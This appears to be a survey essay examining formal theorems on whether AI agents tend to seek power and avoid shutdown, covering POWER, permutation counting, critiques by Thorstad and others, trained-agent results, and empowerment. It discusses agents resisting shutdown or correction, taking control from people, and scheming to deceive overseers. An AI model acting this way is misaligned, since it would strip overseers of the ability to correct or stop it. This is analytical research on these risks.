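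A policy's visit distribution is the number of times the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to L1. If it instead alternates between L1 and L2, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 0.2 in L1 and 0.8 in L2, staying has a value of 2 and alternating has a value of about 4.8.

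The visit distributions available from a state make up the agent's option set there. Off has one, and L1 has two, staying and alternating. R1 has three: staying in R1, moving to R2 and staying there, or alternating between them. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward, so Turner and colleagues call it dominated and leave it out of their comparisons.

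### How POWER measures an agent's prospects

One prominent view in philosophy is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. We could measure power at a state by finding the value of the best policy from that state for each reward function and averaging over a goal distribution. Turner and colleagues find two faults in this average. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent cannot change. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). If rewards average 1/2, the average value of being in Off is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999, though the agent has the same control in both cases.

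Their measure, POWER, corrects both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s for the reward function R, and E is the average over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per time step.

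Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the calculation gives:

| State | Average value of the best policy | Minus the starting reward | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 5.79 | 5.29 | 0.59 |
| R1 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.67 |

From R1 the agent can spend all its remaining time in the better of two states, so its POWER is 2/3 whatever the discount rate. From L1 it can reach the better of L1 and L2 at the next step, but it has to be in L1 at the step after that. Its expected reward therefore alternates between 2/3 and 1/2, starting with 2/3, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). If γ is close to 0, this is close to 2/3, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to return to L1 afterwards. As γ rises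 to 1, it falls to 7/12.

An agent has the most POWER in a state from which it can reach every state in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. With eight states and uniform rewards, that maximum is 8/9. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, or at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent can therefore gain or lose much POWER only through steps it can't easily reverse.

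They say that one action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Going right therefore seeks POWER compared with going left, and going left seeks it compared with shutting down, at least with uniform rewards.

### Counting permutations

Other goal distributions give different results. If we are certain that the agent is rewarded only for being in Off, then Off has the most POWER. To say that Off "usually" has less, Turner and colleagues need a way of counting goals that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

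They use permutations of a reward function, which keep the same list of rewards but change which states get them. For example, the function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to every other state has eight permutations, counting itself, one for each state that could have the reward. If the reward is in Off, the agent should shut down. If it is in L1, L2 or the left entrance, the agent should go left, and if it is in R1, R2 or the right entrance, the agent should go right. If it is at the start, the agent has already collected it and the choice makes no difference. So going left is best under three permutations, going right under three and shutting down under one.

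Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour A over B when, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour A as strictly favour B. They compare this to a vote among the permutations, which A may tie but cannot lose. In the example, right ties with left and beats Off. They define "most distributions" the same way, by permuting the states in a whole goal distribution. A single known reward function counts as a distribution with all its probability on that function, so the theorems cover it too.

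Counting permutations gives each one equal weight, though Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that we might expect some to be more likely than others in practice. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states doesn't change the reward distribution, so the result of the count means that A is at least as likely as B to be optimal. The two-door example uses this kind of symmetric goal distribution.

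### Why larger option sets win the vote

One option set contains a copy of another if swapping states in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. R1 has more options than L1 in this sense. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying in L1 into staying in R1, and alternating in the left room into alternating in the right room. Both are available from R1, and so is settling in R2. L1's option set contains no copy of R1's, because the agent can't settle in L2.

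The theorem follows from this swap. Let R be any reward function for which L1 is worth more than R1, and let R′ be the function we get from R by making the swap. An agent in R1 with the goal R′ can do at least as well as an agent in L1 with the goal R, because it has copies of all the same options. An agent in L1 with the goal R′ can do no better than an agent in R1 with the goal R, because all its options are copies of options there. Writing V for optimal value,

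V(R1, R′) ≥ V(L1, R) > V(R1, R) ≥ V(L1, R′)

so R′ makes R1 worth more than L1. Every reward function that favours L1 therefore has a partner that favours R1. No two share a partner, because repeating the swap returns us to the original function. At least as many permutations must favour R1 as favour L1.

Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole distributions. They prove that if one state's option set contains a copy of another state's undominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has an undominated option outside that copy, as R1 does, it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions.

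Their second main result compares two actions, each leading to a part of the environment that the agent can't otherwise reach and can't come back from. If the options that follow the first action contain a copy of those that follow the second, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions, and it also tends to seek POWER. This goes further than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 1, which shows only that an agent may take a cheap lunch. The result is a version of Goal Pursuit, the claim about what agents will do, but it covers only optimal agents and averages over permuted goals.

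The claim that optimal agents seek POWER isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example where going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. With uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Going north keeps more long-run outcomes available, but it is a detour for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a minority of them can outweigh a small loss for the rest.

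The two results also need a close match between environments. If chance affects one side of a fork slightly differently from the other, there may be no exact copy. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy, and to apply their results more widely, they rely on a theorem about agents that consider only the long run.

### Why shutdown counts as a small set

An agent's average reward over an unlimited future depends only on the share of time it eventually spends in each state, not on what happens before it settles into its final routine. In the small environment, it can end up always in Off, always in L1, evenly split between L1 and L2, always in R1, or always in R2. It could also alternate between R1 and R2, but that never earns more than staying in the better of the two. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of such long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither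 shares any states with the remaining outcomes, then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set.

With uniform rewards, going right is optimal for about 47 percent of these agents, going left for 29 percent and shutting down for 24 percent. Going right is optimal more often than either alternative, but not for a majority of agents. "Most" in these theorems always refers to a comparison between two options.

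Agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, as long as they could stay in some other state instead. For a robot in a room, this only means that it probably won't idle forever in one given spot, though it may well pass through that spot. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so to end up anywhere else, the agent has to avoid shutdown altogether.

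Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement fixed but vary the reward function. If moving left means immediate death, it leads only to a "game over" screen, whereas staying alive lets the player reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. In a thesis, Turner (2022) extends the theorems to agents that choose less than optimally, and concludes that an agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with ours.

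An agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future also ignores any finite one-time loss, however large. In the two-door example, a fixed penalty led most agents to choose the smaller option set, but here a fight over the off switch could be worthwhile whatever finite amount of reward the agent lost in it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in POWER persists when γ is slightly below 1, but they leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

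### Does avoiding shutdown mean disempowering people?

Thorstad argues that these theorems support the wrong premise in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. They bear on what he calls Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals would lead it to disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. This claim is a reply to the objection that we could turn a dangerous system off. It doesn't show that the system would try to disempower anyone.

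Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They have not proved this, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek POWER disempower others.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent might take resources to widen its options and to stop people from narrowing them. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people may also close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent with some bias towards keeping options open need not do everything possible to that end. The second is to treat POWER itself as the power that people should worry about. But an agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help humanity, save the whales or drink green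 tea. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the theorems are compatible with an agent that seeks power by shutting itself down, if it values shutdown most.

A defender can reply that the theorems apply to any irreversible choice where the outcomes available on one side contain a copy of those on the other, not only to shutdown. Suppose an agent could settle in any of 3 lasting outcomes if it left people in charge, and in any of 12 others if it took control. With independent, identically distributed rewards, taking control is best for 12/15, or 80 percent, of goals. Resisting shutdown may also require taking some control from the people who could shut the agent down, and Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

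This reply depends on the numbers 3 and 12. If nine of the twelve outcomes needed willing human partners, taking control would leave only three and remove the advantage. The agent would also have to succeed in taking control. Tarsney argues that convergence results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. His model uses finite decision trees, while Turner and colleagues use endless paths through states. An agent with that chance might lose few options by taking control. For an agent that can gain only a little influence, and may be punished for trying, the theorems by themselves don't settle which side of the fork leaves more options.

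### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection uses the counting argument to reach a reassuring conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can't leave. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, and each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, its option set contains copies of the options in both rooms. Most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland, by the same theorem used to show that most favour the right-hand room over the left.

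Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and the reward for each lasting outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. With one shutdown outcome and three dangerous ones, shutdown is best for 1/4 of goals. If Dreamland offers six harmless outcomes in place of shutdown, and the three dangerous ones stay the same, a harmless outcome is best for 6/9, or 2/3, of goals. With 297 harmless outcomes, the share rises to 99 percent.

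Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then we could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these ways of counting sheep are much alike, and value them alike, then they can no longer argue that shutdown is unattractive because it is only one state, since that argument assumes that the number of states matters.

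The second answer seems better, and a defender can accept it and still keep part of the argument. Shutdown counts as one option because a switched-off agent makes no further choices, however finely we describe the world around it. An agent in Dreamland does make choices, but if its goal concerns something outside Dreamland, those choices are worth almost nothing to it. If the agent gives all six harmless outcomes the same reward, they count as one again and their share falls back to 1/4. Suppose a fraction q of goals distinguish all six and the rest treat them as identical. A harmless outcome is then best for a share 1/4 + 5q/12 of goals, which exceeds one half only when q is above 0.6.

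So Dreamland works as a safety measure only if agents care a good deal about the differences between the harmless states inside it. But the defender's answer assumes that agents' goals distinguish the outcomes outside Dreamland more sharply than those inside it, and the permutation count includes no such assumption. If one reward function gives all six harmless states the same reward, many of its permutations give them different rewards, and each permutation counts equally. (Other derivations also depend on how we divide the world into outcomes.) The theorem still holds, but the Dreamland example shows that we can't apply it to a real agent until we know which differences between outcomes matter to that agent.

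### Permuted goals and the agent's own goals

Thorstad objects that an agent follows its own goal, so permuting that goal tells us little about what the agent will do. In his example, an agent in the eight-state environment assigns a reward of 3 to Off, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to the start and the two entrances, so it shuts down. Swapping the rewards of Off and one of the right-hand states makes it go right, and swapping those of Off and L1 makes it go left. These rewards can be distributed over the eight states in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutting down is strictly best in only 321 of them, or about 19 percent, but the agent with the original rewards shuts down every time.

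Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two ways to read the claim about permutations. It might describe how an agent reasons when it is uncertain about its rewards. But such an agent already accounts for that uncertainty when it calculates expected reward, so it has no further reason to consider permutations. Or the claim might mean that designers could easily have produced an agent with one of the permuted goals. On this reading, getting an agent that accepts shutdown is a matter of luck, and if we trained many agents like it, many would resist shutdown.

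Thorstad doubts that such agents are merely lucky. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had the opposite values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping ranks first in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values. Adding more crimes would lower that proportion without making the man more likely to commit one. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data could reliably come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

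The 2024 paper objects that the theorems treat an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but model it with simple rewards attached to states, which leaves out any reasoning about whether it should. It also objects that the theorems show little about agents with even moderate moral understanding and motivation. A defender can answer that a reward function on states can also represent a moral agent's verdicts, as long as those verdicts depend only on which states the agent visits. An agent can also understand morality without being motivated by it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies. Thorstad accepts that an agent might understand what is wrong with disempowering people and do it anyway, but he wants an argument that AI agents would be like this.

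The best reply to the objection about permutations is that the count only represents our ignorance of the agent's goal, as the symmetric distribution did in the two-door example. We don't have to believe that the agent could easily have had a different goal. Similarly, somebody who doesn't know which of four doors hides a prize can give each door a probability of 1/4, even if nobody would ever have put the prize behind the fourth.

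Turner and colleagues present their result in roughly this way, writing that "in the absence of prior information" we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. This information still matters even though the theorems hold for every distribution. If we are 90 percent sure that an agent values Off most, more permutations of our belief point away from Off than towards it, but we have no reason to adopt those permuted beliefs.

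Information about how an agent was designed can greatly change the estimate of whether it will accept shutdown. If designers have an 80 percent chance of making an agent that accepts shutdown, and the agent's goal is completely random when they fail, then with shutdown as one of 100 lasting outcomes, the agent accepts shutdown with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 80 percent. The counting argument barely affects that figure. It does imply that 99 percent of failures would avoid shutdown, which would matter a great deal if one failure could be catastrophic. But that share could be far smaller if failures mostly produce goals close to the intended one rather than random goals.

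Turner later doubted the theorems' relevance for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the work, in which he called its narrow technical claims correct but the piece "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it portrayed the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it. An optimal policy maximizes its reward function by definition, but a system trained with rewards may not have reward as its goal. If it doesn't, permuting the rewards used in training won't necessarily permute the system's goals in the same way.

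## Agents that choose imperfectly or are trained

No real agent chooses perfectly, so the theorems about optimal policies would be of little use for predicting what real agents do if they required perfect choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with a much broader class of decision-makers and keeps the method of counting permutations. The tendency to stay alive still holds, even for agents that try to get as little utility as possible, so it must come from something other than good decision-making.

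### Redirecting a decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli treat an agent as a procedure that takes parameters and returns the probability of each choice. The parameters may be a utility function or any other settings that affect what the agent does. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging its parameters can redirect its choices from A to B.

In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent gives death a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. If it maximizes utility, it goes left. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Because these two permutations redirect the agent, maximization is 2-retargetable from death to fruit. A procedure that selects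 death whatever its parameters is not retargetable.

In general, a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if n permutations each turn any parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. The new settings must all be distinct and within the range under consideration. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many permutations of any setting then favour B as favour A. The proof is the pairing argument from the optimal-policy theorems, with n partners for each setting instead of one. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations favour B, which is two thirds for Pac-Man.

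The theorems about optimal policies guaranteed only that the larger option set would be preferred under at least as many assignments of utilities to outcomes as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that a set with 500 times as many options would be preferred under at least 500 times as many assignments, and Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of this. Their result requires the larger set to contain 500 copies of the smaller one, and simply having more options isn't enough. Suppose one door leads to X for certain, and another lets the agent choose between a 70% chance of Y with a 30% chance of Z, or the reverse. If X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9 and 0 in an unknown order, a maximizer takes X whenever it is worth 10 or 9, since the better gamble is worth only 7 when X is worth 9. It therefore takes X in four of the six orders, although the other door offers twice as many options.

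### Satisficers, minimizers and random choosers

A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 3, Pac-Man accepts outcomes worth 10 or 5 but not an outcome worth 0. If death is worth 0, he picks between the two fruits and always survives. If death is worth 10 or 5, he picks between death and one of the fruits, so he survives half the time. The table compares this satisficer with other agents over the six permutations of the utilities.

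| How the agent chooses | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The theorem holds for the satisficer because 2 is at least twice 0. But only a third of the permutations strictly favour survival, not the two thirds that Turner and Tadepalli state for this example.

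The average chance of survival is the same in every row because none of these agents responds to anything about an outcome except its utility. Over the six permutations, death, the cherry and the apple take each utility equally often, so the agent picks each of them a third of the time on average and survives two thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes rules that choose better options with higher probability, and quantilizers, which pick at random from some top fraction of the options. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. These different rules agree because they share this symmetry, so adding more of them provides little further support.

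The result counts against the hope that agents would accept shutdown more readily if they optimized less hard. Suppose shutdown is one of 100 outcomes with randomly ordered utilities, and a satisficer picks at random from the best 50. Shutdown is among the best 50 half the time, and the satisficer then picks it one time in 50, so it shuts down in 1 percent of cases, the same rate as a maximizer.

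When an agent chooses at random among all outcomes, the theorem no longer explains its survival by what survival is useful for. A maximizer can use the extra options on the right, since one of them may be its favourite. The random chooser has no use for them and usually survives only because most outcomes involve surviving. Turner and Tadepalli still call this power-seeking, because a living Pac-Man keeps more options open than a dead one. But instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents have reason to do, and the random chooser's survival serves no goal.

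### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

The count also depends on what the parameters describe. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If an agent's parameters assign a reward to each move, climbing down has the highest reward in only one fifth of permutations, so the agent usually dies. If they instead assign rewards to what the player will see much later in the game, most permutations favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful to designers.

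For a system that learns, they apply the definition to the training process. The parameters are then the rewards that designers choose, and the output is a probability distribution over trained policies. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the temple's first room under any rewards of the kind they consider, so permuting those rewards cannot send it elsewhere. They expect a better explorer, such as Go-Explore, to be far more retargetable. They speculate that improving training methods generally makes them more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced methods would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

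But designers don't pick a setting at random, and if they can easily redirect a training process, they can also direct it towards accepting shutdown. Thorstad (2024) similarly objects that theorems that assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results needn't worry us if an AI's goals match ours. For instance, they would want a robot mapmaker to avoid deactivation. But they doubt that anyone yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents.

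### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals compatible with the agent's training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. A goal belongs to the training-compatible set if the agent's choice in every state it visited during training is optimal for that goal.

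Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end, since both goals fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training and can't get from the new state to any state it did visit. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that each goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely to be the agent's goal.

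The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. So if shutting down is best, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states. Swapping its reward with that of a recurrent state makes staying on better. The swap affects only states the agent never saw, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training equally well. With n recurrent states there are n such swaps, and by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90 percent if there are nine recurrent states.

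The actual share can be much higher than this minimum. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, the agent can settle at once in any of nine states, and all rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Settling in a state is worth ten times its reward, while shutdown gives its reward only once. Shutdown is therefore best only if its reward is more than ten times as large as each of the other nine, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as the Off state does in Turner and colleagues' model, it would be best one time in ten. The result depends heavily on how the model represents an agent that values being switched off, and neither choice is obviously right.

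The assumption about negative rewards matters too. Suppose shutting down gives a one-time reward of −1, and the only other available state gives −0.2 per visit. If the visits add up to the equivalent of ten after discounting, staying on totals −2, so shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives −0.2 and staying on totals −10, so shutting down is better by an even wider margin. Agents that receive negative rewards in every available state would therefore tend to prefer shutting down.

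The proof also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, an assumption Krakovna and Kramar do not list. Suppose the agent could have left the training area but didn't. A goal with large, lasting rewards outside would have made it leave, so its behavior in training rules that goal out. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of a recurrent state could turn a compatible goal into one that is ruled out, and the count would then fail. The argument works best when the agent is trained in a closed environment, such as a simulation with no way out.

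The assumption that unseen states get random rewards is harder to defend, and CoinRun is evidence against it. If the agent's goal had worked this way, the agent would have had no consistent reason to run to the end of the new levels. It seems to have learned a simple goal that carried over. Thorstad argues that goals carry over better as systems train in a wider range of environments. That may be too optimistic about which goals systems learn, but it suggests that the rewards of unseen states depend on those of seen ones. The proof requires that we can permute the rewards of unseen states freely.

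### A test within one family

Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption that agents choose optimally, and Krakovna and Kramar replaced the full range of goals with the goals that fit an agent's training. Both papers kept the permutation count, and both results depend on one side of a choice offering more outcomes than the other. Krakovna and Kramar take their central theorem directly from Turner and Tadepalli. Thorstad notes that most power-seeking theorems other than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's build on the model of Turner and colleagues.

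These papers therefore test the robustness of one family of models and do not argue from new premises. They show that the conclusion does not depend on perfect choice. They also treat permuted goals as equally likely, so they could not reveal a mistake in that assumption. Tarsney holds that results depending on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, and Krakovna and Kramar's random draw is such an assumption.

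### Turner's reassessment

Turner came to doubt the argument from counting objectives. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) had predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 percent, unless the field changed course.

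In March 2024, Turner went further than he had in his 2023 note on the optimal-policy theorems. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) attacks a counting argument for scheming, which is when an AI system deceives people about its goals so that it can gain power later. According to the argument, many more goals would lead a system to scheme than not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner replies that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. More than 10^430,000,000 functions give the right answers to those 992 problems, and almost all of them get most of the other sums wrong. Yet trained networks do learn to add. We therefore can't predict which function training will find by counting the functions that fit the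 training data.

In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both of his papers on power-seeking. His objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramar, who draw a goal at random from all those that fit the training, treating each as equally likely. The failed prediction about addition rested on the same assumption about the functions that fit the data.

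He also gives reasons not to dismiss the work. In his note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he says the paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically than the earlier work. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan by scoring outcomes with an internal utility function, whatever rewards their designers used in training. He also allows that counting the settings of a network's internal parameters might predict what training produces better than counting functions, although nobody understands those settings well enough to do it.

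The 2024 essay's argument is also limited to systems that learn from text and then receive light training on human feedback. Turner sets aside training that deliberately produces autonomous agents, though he does worry about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter asks about a harder case, in which developers train a powerful system for a very long time to achieve specific outcomes in many environments. The addition example doesn't show that such a system would accept shutdown. Training might reliably give it a simple goal, like the CoinRun agent's, and if it could achieve that goal only while switched on, it would have a reason to stay on that doesn't depend on counting goals.

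## Empowerment as a measure of control over the future

POWER averages an agent's prospects over many possible goals. Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about its future state, and it doesn't use goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that wouldn't need redesigning for each new body or task. They summed up the drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They had noticed that money, high rank among chimpanzees and a wide choice of moves in the board game Othello all let whoever has them do more.

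### Control in bits

The mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state is how much, on average, seeing only that state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the actions. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

This amount depends on the agent's habits. If it always turns left, the observer already knows what it did and learns nothing from the result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the maximum over every way of choosing actions:

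E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on the actions available to the agent, whichever ones it actually takes.

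For example, consider an agent with a lever that lights either a red or a green lamp. If the lever always lights the lamp the agent chooses, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the wrong lamp lights 10 percent of the time, it has 0.53 bits, and if the wrong lamp lights half the time, it has none.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions, and the second term is zero when actions fully determine the result. The first term is greatest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely, which gives log₂ N bits for N states. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) expresses this result in terms of distinct sensor readings, so a difference the agent can't perceive doesn't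 count.

### Boxes, mazes and kitchens

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. This increase disappears if the agent can't sense the box.

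In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells that were closer to the others. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that adding a predator would change these values, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. The experiments measured empowerment but did not include an agent that used it to choose actions.

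Later researchers trained agents to maximize empowerment, though not always their own. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase the influence of a simulated human's actions on the future. The assistant did not know what the human wanted. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it tried to infer the human's reward, and 5 when it used an earlier empowerment method.

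Myers and colleagues also describe how such an assistant could go wrong. If it considered only a couple's options, it might try to prevent them from having a child, because parents can't travel as freely. Maximizing one person's empowerment can also reduce a bystander's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a preprint in which an assistant did this in 27 to 56 percent of computer-generated environments.

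### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of several final states, where it stays for good. If rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two measures give:

| Final states within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024/1,025 |

For N final states, empowerment is log₂ N and POWER is N/(N + 1), so both measures rank these situations in the same order. But each doubling of N adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER never exceeds 1. An agent with a thousand options can already expect one of them to be almost as good as possible.

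The two measures can therefore rank gambles differently. Suppose one action leads to a state with 8 final states within reach, and another leads with equal probability to a state with 1 or a state with 1,024. The gamble has higher average empowerment (5 bits versus 3) but lower average POWER (0.75 versus 0.89). An agent maximizing expected empowerment would risk being trapped to gain options that most goals have little use for.

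In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe other disagreements between empowerment and POWER, which arise because the standard version of empowerment considers only a single future moment. For example, a robot might have to return to a crossroads after every visit to one of two rooms. Starting at the crossroads, it has 1 bit of empowerment over any odd number of steps and none over any even number. Whoever uses the measure has to choose the number of steps, and empowerment doesn't converge as that number grows. POWER counts rewards at every step, so it converges as the discount rate approaches 1.

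They also show that empowerment can miss choices made along the way. Suppose there are two houses, each with two halls and two rooms, and an agent walks through one hall and then stays in one room forever. In the first house each hall leads to a different room, and in the second both halls lead to both rooms. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment in either house, however many steps ahead we look. But in the second house it can always choose both the better hall and the better room, so its POWER is 0.67 there and 0.62 in the first house, given uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate of 0.5.

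Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring information about the agent's whole path. The agent would then have 2 bits in the second house and 1 in the first. *Empowerment*, a 2005 companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, had already allowed for this by letting the formula use a sequence of sensor readings.

### Control as a final goal

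An agent built to maximize its own empowerment will seek control because its designers made control its final goal. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field, treats zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so such an agent automatically has a reason to avoid dying. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because that would stop it from playing chess, but an empowerment maximizer would resist even if it had no task. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence of what agents with other goals would do.

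Salge and colleagues do offer a reason to expect the drive in living things. Most people would rather own a corkscrew, even when they have no bottle to open, and Salge and colleagues suggest that this kind of preparedness is a useful proxy for evolutionary fitness. They propose that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, but they say the evidence isn't yet conclusive. This hypothesis is about evolved organisms, not about arbitrary goals.

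To derive power-seeking from empowerment, we would need to show that more empowerment helps with most goals, and that an agent with just one of those goals would therefore pursue empowerment.

### Does control bring success?

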